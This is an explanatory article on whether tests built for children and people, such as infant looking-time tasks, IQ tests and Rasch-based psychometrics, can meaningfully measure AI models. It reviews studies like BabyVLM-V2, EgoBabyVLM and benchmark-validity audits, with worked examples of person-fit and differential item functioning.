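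The small model did best on tasks that it could solve by comparing pictures. In the left/right task, for example, the correct answer is an exact copy of the picture in the question. The model did much worse when it had to connect words with things. Learning what words refer to is perhaps the most obvious thing an infant could get from a caregiver's speech, yet the model scored only 7 points above guessing on picture vocabulary, even after more than 22,000 practice examples.

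The skills the model learned were also narrow. It scored close to chance on looking while listening and subitising, although these tasks closely resemble picture vocabulary and counting. It got 13 of 24 items right on "who has more" from the original NIH test, where guessing would give 12. Its average fell from 64 to 49 percent when the team built the tasks from Ego4D, a collection of video from adults' point of view. On the Ego4D version, GPT-4o beat it at counting by 62 to 42.

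The model did worse when it was trained only on the tasks, without the infant video, especially when there were few task examples. But the paper compares finished models, so it doesn't show whether a model trained this way acquires abilities in the same order as children.

### From a glance to a multiple-choice answer

A baby who hears "dog" might look at the dog 65 percent of the time, which gives researchers a graded answer without their having to explain the task. An eye tracker can also record how quickly she turned to it. *DevBench* uses part of this information by comparing the proportion of looking time with the model's probabilities, whereas the DevCV Toolbox records only whether the answer was right.

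Adding options also adds task demands. The small model's failure on the looking-while-listening task could mean that it doesn't know the words or can't handle a type of question it never practised. Its low score on picture vocabulary suggests that limited vocabulary is at least part of the problem. An infant could fail the same task for a different reason, such as preferring the other picture.

Some conversions change the ability being tested as well as the response format. In the original delayed-response task, a creature moves behind one of two walls, and the child has to remember which one during a short pause. Such scenes are rare in video from cameras worn on toddlers' heads, so Wang and colleagues mostly used clips in which the camera turns away from an object. The model has to work out which edge or corner of the frame the object crossed. This mainly tests the ability to follow motion,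 and the model can still use the frames while it answers. With eight options, adults chose the exact edge or corner only 64 percent of the time.

In the original memory task, children learn which animals they have already fed and then wait six to eight minutes before the test, whereas the model is tested immediately, with all the earlier pictures still in its input. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their version tests only whether a model can retrieve something from its current input. GPT-5's near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a toddler who has to remember the animals after a break.

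The norms don't apply to the new scores either. The original vocabulary test adapts to the child and converts the answers into an ability estimate for the child's age, while the DevCV Toolbox reports the percentage correct on new pictures. As with ChildAgentEval, someone would have to give the new items to children to find out what a score means. Wang and colleagues have human scores only from 11 adults. They plan to test children online on some of the tasks, but expect this to take a couple of years.

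Restrictions on sharing make direct comparisons even harder. The *DevBench* team couldn't share some of the pictures from two of the infant studies and replaced them, so the models didn't see all the same pictures as the children. SAYCam, which was recorded in families' homes, is available only to non-profit institutions.

### Does matching the input make the comparison fairer?

A model trained on internet data may know a word that a toddler doesn't simply because the word appeared a million times in its training data. Limiting that data removes the advantage, so any remaining differences are more likely to come from how the model and the child learn. Researchers can also restrict the test to words that the model has had a chance to learn.

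Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) applied this idea more strictly in *EgoBabyVLM*. They criticise earlier developmental benchmarks for having few items and for testing words that may not appear in small training sets. Their test, Machine-DevBench, has about 3,700 two-option questions and takes its words from each model's training data. They trained two kinds of model, one that matches pictures with text and one that writes captions, on similar amounts of material from different sources. One source was infant video from BabyView, which has 863 hours from 31 children.

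| Training material | Matching model | Caption-writing model |
|---|---|---|
| Infants' video | 54 | 51 |
| Adults' first-person video | 51 | 49 |
| Instructional video | 56 | 52 |
| Photographs with captions | 67 | 62 |
| The same, with 75% of the captions shuffled | 61 | 51 |
| The same, with all captions shuffled | 49 | 49 |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the models learned almost nothing about word meanings from the infant video. Lin and colleagues argue that this is because parents' speech often doesn't describe what the child is looking at. The results with shuffled captions support this explanation, since breaking the link between words and pictures steadily lowered the scores. But the matching model still got 61 percent when three quarters of the captions were wrong, so any link that this kind of model can use in the infant video must be very weak.

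This result fits the small model's poor vocabulary score in BabyVLM-V2. It also suggests that the model's better scores depend heavily on help that no infant gets. Wang and colleagues used models trained on far more data, taken from the web, to select the moments in the infants' recordings when speech matched the picture, and GPT-4o to label objects for the practice examples. Without the selection step, the average fell from 64 to 56 percent, and the left/right score from 96 to 42.

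The amount of data doesn't match either. A child is awake for roughly 9,000 hours between 6 and 32 months, and all the SAYCam recordings together amount to about 5 percent of that. This puts the model at a disadvantage, but it also went through the same images up to 100 times in one stage of training. Its transcripts also had the words already separated, whereas infants have to find them in a stream of sound.

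More importantly, a model trained on recordings can't interact with what was filmed. A toddler who wonders whether a cup is empty can tip it over, while the model is trained only on what the filmed child happened to do. When that child points at a dog, her mother may say "dog", but she never responds to the model's output or corrects its mistakes. Lin and colleagues list gaze, pointing and the effects of actions among the cues that future models may need. They also note that speech often refers to something that has just happened or is about to, a link that a model trained on single frames can't pick up.

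These differences make a failure hard to interpret. If a model learns few words from infant video, the cause may be a poor learning method, too little data or the model's inability to ask questions. A success would be more informative. If a model learned a word from the recordings alone, without help from web-trained systems, that would show that the word can be learned without a body or a conversation partner, though not that children learn it that way.

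## Whether the same score means the same thing in a child and a model

Developers can solve many of the problems in the earlier sections by keeping their questions secret, testing more children and giving the same items to children and models. Even if they did all this, and a model got the same raw score on a real Wechsler test as the average eight-year-old, we wouldn't know whether the model had an eight-year-old's abilities. The norms describe children, and a child's score is evidence of much more than the ability to answer the questions on the test.

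Psychologists can learn a lot from a short test because the children in a norm sample have grown up in broadly similar ways, so those who are good at one skill tend to be good at others. Researchers have to check whether the same is true of models.

### The case against human tests for machines

Interpreting a program's IQ score as if it were a person's can be badly misleading, as an undergraduate project from 2003 shows. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes the program, which had about 960 lines, plus a list of 25,143 words, and took a quarter of a semester to write. It could handle a few common types of IQ question, such as continuing the series 7, 10, 13, 16. On all other types, it got the score that random guessing would give on average. It still scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests.

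How well people continue a series is closely related to g, so a few series questions are a good way to estimate a person's general ability. If a program was written to continue series, answering those questions correctly shows only that the program works. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a test's loading on g can't be carried over from people to machines.

They argue that adding questions the program can't answer would produce a test that mainly separates people from current machines, like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Reading distorted letters was hard for software, but it reveals little about a person's intelligence. The test would also need new questions every time the software improved.

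Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also object that machines have no natural population to provide a norm. Programmers can write software with almost any pattern of abilities, including software that fails easy items and passes hard ones. They therefore prefer tests whose difficulty is defined mathematically, for example by the length of the shortest program that generates a series. But the student's program also scored slightly better than people on a test built this way, so a difficulty scale that doesn't depend on people isn't enough either.

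Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to language models in the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. They compare giving a model a human test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. In their view, a human test can fail either because its items relate to the ability differently in models, or because the ability doesn't exist in models in the form that psychologists describe in people.

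The argument is strongest against broad conclusions. If a model solves 95 of 100 new fraction problems, chosen at random from a clearly defined set, that shows it can solve problems of that kind, even without a norm. Claiming that the model has a ten-year-old's mathematical ability requires a norm. The student's program is also an extreme case, since today's models do well on many tests that their designers did not have in mind. And a conclusion that lacks validation is unsupported but may still be true. Some human tests may work well for models, though researchers have to test this.

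### Opposite answers, same ability estimate

The Rasch model shows how two very different test takers can get the same score. Suppose a child and an AI model take ten items with difficulties from −2.25 to 2.25, in steps of 0.5. The child gets the five easiest right, and the AI model gets the five hardest right.

Multiplying the Rasch probabilities of all ten answers gives the probability of the whole set:

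P(answers) = exp(r × θ − S) / [(1 + exp(θ − δ₁)) × … × (1 + exp(θ − δ₁₀))]

Here r is the number of right answers, and S is the sum of the difficulties of the items answered correctly. The ability estimate is the value of θ that makes this probability highest. S is the only part of the formula that depends on which items were right, and it changes the probability by the same factor at every θ, so it doesn't affect the estimate. The estimate therefore depends only on how many of the ten items were right. With five right, the child and the AI model both get θ = 0.

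S does affect how probable the answers are. S is −6.25 for the child and 6.25 for the AI model, so the child's answers are about 270,000 times (exp(12.5)) as probable as the model's. Someone with θ = 0 would give the child's set of answers about one time in 20 and the AI model's about one time in five million.

Psychologists use person-fit statistics to detect answers like these. A common one takes the difference between each result (1 or 0) and the predicted probability p of a correct answer, squares it, divides by p × (1 − p) and averages over the items. The average should be around 1 if the Rasch model describes the test taker well.

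| Difficulty (δ) | Chance of a right answer at θ = 0 | Child | Misfit | AI model | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.25 | 90% | Right | 0.11 | Wrong | 9.49 |
| −1.75 | 85% | Right | 0.17 | Wrong | 5.75 |
| −1.25 | 78% | Right | 0.29 | Wrong | 3.49 |
| −0.75 | 68% | Right | 0.47 | Wrong | 2.12 |
| −0.25 | 56% | Right | 0.78 | Wrong | 1.28 |
| 0.25 | 44% | Wrong | 0.78 | Right | 1.28 |
| 0.75 | 32% | Wrong | 0.47 | Right | 2.12 |
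| 1.25 | 22% | Wrong | 0.29 | Right | 3.49 |
| 1.75 | 15% | Wrong | 0.17 | Right | 5.75 |
| 2.25 | 10% | Wrong | 0.11 | Right | 9.49 |
| Average | | | 0.36 | | 4.43 |

The child's 0.36 means that the answers are more orderly than expected, which is harmless on such a short test. The AI model's 4.43 means that θ = 0 describes it poorly. Anyone relying on that estimate would expect the model to get 90 percent of the easiest items right.

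A high value doesn't show what caused the misfit. The AI model may have memorised the hard items, or it may have failed to make out the pictures in the easy ones. The statistic also doesn't work for a perfect score, because the estimate of θ is then infinite.

A test for differential item functioning compares how two groups with the same total score do on a single item. Suppose many children and many models take a test, and an analyst selects those with five right answers. If 85 percent of these children and 20 percent of these models get a counting item right, the odds are 5.67 to 1 for the children and 0.25 to 1 for the models. The children's odds are about 23 times as high. If the item worked the same way in both groups, the ratio would be near 1.

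This method can only find items that stand out from the rest. If contamination made every item easier for models by the same amount, the models' total scores would rise, the analyst would match them with more able children, and no item would look unusual. If instead all models behaved like the one in the example, all ten items would show a difference, leaving none that worked the same way in both groups and could link their scores.

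### What real answers show

Ken Hanson and Ben Sorenson had ChatGPT take multiple-choice chemistry exams repeatedly. Florida State University reports that it sometimes got every easier question wrong and every hard question right. Hanson and Sorenson used Rasch fit statistics to tell its answers from students' with almost 100 percent accuracy. Strugatski and Alexandron propose a similar way to catch cheating in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (2024). In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues look for the items that distinguish humans from chatbots.

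If fit statistics can pick out ChatGPT so reliably, its ability estimate on those exams didn't mean the same thing as a student's. But the result applies to those exams and that version of ChatGPT. A newer model that gets nearly everything right would make too few errors to show much of a pattern.

Sühr and colleagues checked whether a test's factor structure carries over, using a personality questionnaire. The usual equation for an item is

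answer = intercept + loading × trait + remainder

If the loadings are equal in two groups, researchers can compare how the trait relates to other variables in each group. To compare the groups' average scores, they also need equal intercepts. Otherwise, people with the same level of the trait would answer differently depending on their group.

In a sample of 470 people, the questionnaire statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36 percent of the variance in the answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 60-statement questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6 percent. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the statements.

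This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 100 runs of one model aren't like 100 different people. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable. Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 language models is a better test for abilities, and the human factor structure didn't fit there either.

A good match between loadings can also mislead. The usual similarity measure sums the products of the two groups' loadings on each item, then divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The result tends to be high when all the loadings are positive. Two unrelated sets of loadings, each spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9, would typically score about 0.92. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as survey respondents, found that random factor solutions could exceed 0.85, a common threshold for similarity, on a questionnaire with 17 items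 and three factors.

Item difficulties don't carry over reliably either. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* describes a case where difficulty estimates from simulated test takers were in the right order but typically off by 1.9 points. The true difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. If they were evenly spread, setting every difficulty to zero would have given a typical error of about 1.2.

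Even among models, the relative difficulty of test items often varies by language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared each item's difficulty in English with its difficulty in other languages, after adjusting for overall differences. On MGSM, a set of translated school maths problems, an average of 48 percent of the items differed significantly from English. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 32 percent did. The average shift on MGSM was 1.14 points on the difficulty scale, enough to change a 50 percent chance of a right answer to 24 or 76 percent, depending on the direction of the shift.

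Swahili had the highest share on MMLU, at 69 percent, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63 percent. No people took the tests for comparison, so it's unclear whether the translations or the models' knowledge of the languages caused the differences. The figures still show that a high correlation between a model's totals in two languages, like the ones in LEVANTE-bench, can hide large changes in individual items.

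### Different reasons for failing

Children and models can also fail the same item for reasons unrelated to the ability it tests. A child may be shy with the examiner or tired after half an hour. A model may answer in a format that the scoring software can't read, or receive an image too blurred to show the relevant detail.

Examiners deal with such problems by giving every child the test in the same way. This works because the same conditions make roughly similar demands on most children, and examiners make exceptions for the others. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose limited means of communication would have severely hindered him on a conventional intelligence test. Testing a child and a model under identical conditions is not fair either, because a spoken question or a touchscreen makes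 different demands on each.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether extra task demands hurt weaker models' performance more, as they often do with younger children. They gave 13 open language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in two formats. For reasoning problems, they either had the model write the answer or checked which of several listed answers it gave the highest probability. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it gave to the sentences.

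They measured the gap between formats in log odds. If a small model gets 60 percent right in the easier format and 20 percent in the harder one, its gap is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = 1.8

A large model that gets 90 percent right in the easier format and 80 percent in the harder one would have a log-odds gap of 0.8. In the real data, the gap was significantly smaller for larger models on number patterns, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage. It also shrank as one model trained. On number patterns and last-word prediction, the ability appeared earlier in training with the easier format.

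The exception was a set of trick questions, on which the larger models tended to choose the intuitive wrong answer. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to give the price of the coat. The intuitive answer is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

Guessing may explain part of the result for number patterns. A model that can't work out the answer will sometimes pick the right one from a list but will hardly ever write it, so it would show a gap without having any hidden ability. The grammar test avoids this problem because both formats have two options, but its result was only just significant (p = 0.046). The evidence from word prediction is stronger (p = 0.005), though these models were trained to predict the next word.

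All 13 were base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions, so question prompts were probably a bigger obstacle for them than for a current chatbot. But small models still have similar problems, as Tan and colleagues found when they tried elaborate prompts.

Larger models may face different demands. As earlier sections described, tools for inspecting pictures and software that improves memory can raise their scores considerably. Whether such help removes an obstacle or supplies part of the ability the model lacks depends on what the test is meant to measure. For example, allowing a notebook is fair in a test of planning but would invalidate a test of memory.

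Lowering a test's demands is therefore not always right. Hu and Frank recommend that researchers state those demands and choose a format that suits their purpose. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can write a grammatical sentence shouldn't switch to multiple choice because more pupils would pass.

### Keeping the methods and dropping the norms

Michael Frank, the developmental psychologist who worked with Hu on that study, argued in *Baby Steps in Evaluating the Capacities of Large Language Models* (2023) that methods from developmental psychology are useful for models even if the norms aren't. Researchers can use items that aren't in the training data, keep the tasks simple and add control questions to rule out other explanations.

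Controls are a good reply to the objection that machines have no normal population, because they compare the same test taker in two situations, whereas a norm compares one test taker with many others. For example, a model that gives the same answer about both bridges in CoreCognition's pair can't be judging their real shapes, regardless of how the average model does.

The controls still have to suit the test taker. Researchers who study infants swap the left and right pictures in case a baby prefers one side. Shuffling the answer options controls for a similar preference in a model, but the model may also have been trained on the question. Even suitable controls can't match a model's performance to a child's age. They can show that a model distinguishes false beliefs from true ones, but not that it does so as well as a six-year-old.

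*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping more of the methods used in testing and applying them to models directly. Researchers would estimate item difficulties from the answers of many models instead of borrowing them from children. One project the paper describes used a Rasch model covering 172 language models and 22 benchmarks. Software chose each model's next question to match its estimated ability, as adaptive tests do for children. This recovered the models' benchmark scores to within 2 percent using between 1 and 18 percent of the questions.

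The same methods can find faulty questions. Truong and colleagues report errors in about 8.8 percent of the items in GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. One item accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". They report that removing the faulty items raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 80.9 to 94.6 percent and moved it from ninth place among 11 models to second. Removing items can't explain all of that rise, because even if DeepSeek-R1 had got every removed item wrong, its score would have risen only to 88.7 percent (80.9/91.2).

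*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* takes a similar approach with 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. It includes person-fit statistics, and its methods can help detect when a company has changed a model without saying so. This is a good use of an unusual set of answers, and it doesn't assume that a person would answer the same way.

A scale built from models' results has weaknesses of its own. Truong and colleagues warn that items may function differently across models, which vary in design and training data far more than a typical group of human test takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) that data from AI benchmarks often doesn't fit the conditions psychologists developed these methods for. Some of the same researchers argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level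 Data Releases* (2026) that developers should publish results for every item. Without those results, nobody else can check person fit or item functioning.

Good statistics also don't establish what a scale measures. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab says that how to define constructs for AI remains unresolved. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the classic requirements that tests of the same ability should agree with one another and that the correlations should distinguish different abilities. The second requirement is hard to meet when bigger models do better on nearly everything.

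A scale built only from models' results can't place a model at a child's age. To do that, the scale would have to share items with a children's scale, and those items would have to work the same way in both groups. LEVANTE's open test items and large sample of children make it a good place to look for such items, though the modest match in item difficulty between children and models suggests that some tasks may have few.

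The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that children and models belong on one scale. The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) presents her case through stories about a golem, a digital child and a pot of stone soup. In the stone soup story, travellers promise to make soup from a stone, but the villagers supply all the ingredients. This fits Gopnik's long-held view that language models pass on what people have already written down, as a library does, whereas children find things out by exploring the world.

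If this is right, a total score depends mainly on the mix of questions. A test with many vocabulary items would put a model far ahead of a six-year-old, while one that required experimenting with an unfamiliar toy might put it far behind. Neither result would be a better estimate of the model's overall level. But separate scores for recalling facts and for exploring could be informative, and the gap between them may not be permanent. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better than earlier models on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

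### How benchmarks are usually validated

Most AI benchmarks fall far short of the standards psychologists expect of a test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper. The table shows how common some of the main weaknesses were.

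| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the ability | 22% |
| A definition that experts dispute | 37% |
| Items chosen at least partly because they were easy to obtain | At least 27% |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84% |
| No evidence of construct validity | 47% |
| No comparison with people | 68% |

These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that require sound or video and those that companies published outside the conferences.

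Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark developers. Developers should define the ability precisely and keep other demands, such as a strict answer format, from affecting the score. They should choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks, and explain the limits of any items they reuse. They should also check for contamination, report uncertainty and analyse the models' errors. Finally, they should justify their claim that the benchmark measures the intended ability.

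One of their examples is the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. This suits students, because the exam is meant to test harder mathematics. But language models can struggle with larger numbers, so a high score on the AIME doesn't show that a model could solve the same problems with less convenient numbers.

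None of the eight recommendations specifically calls for a test of whether items work the same way in people and models, although about a third of the benchmarks compare the two. Such a test would require answers to each item from both groups, as in LEVANTE-bench.
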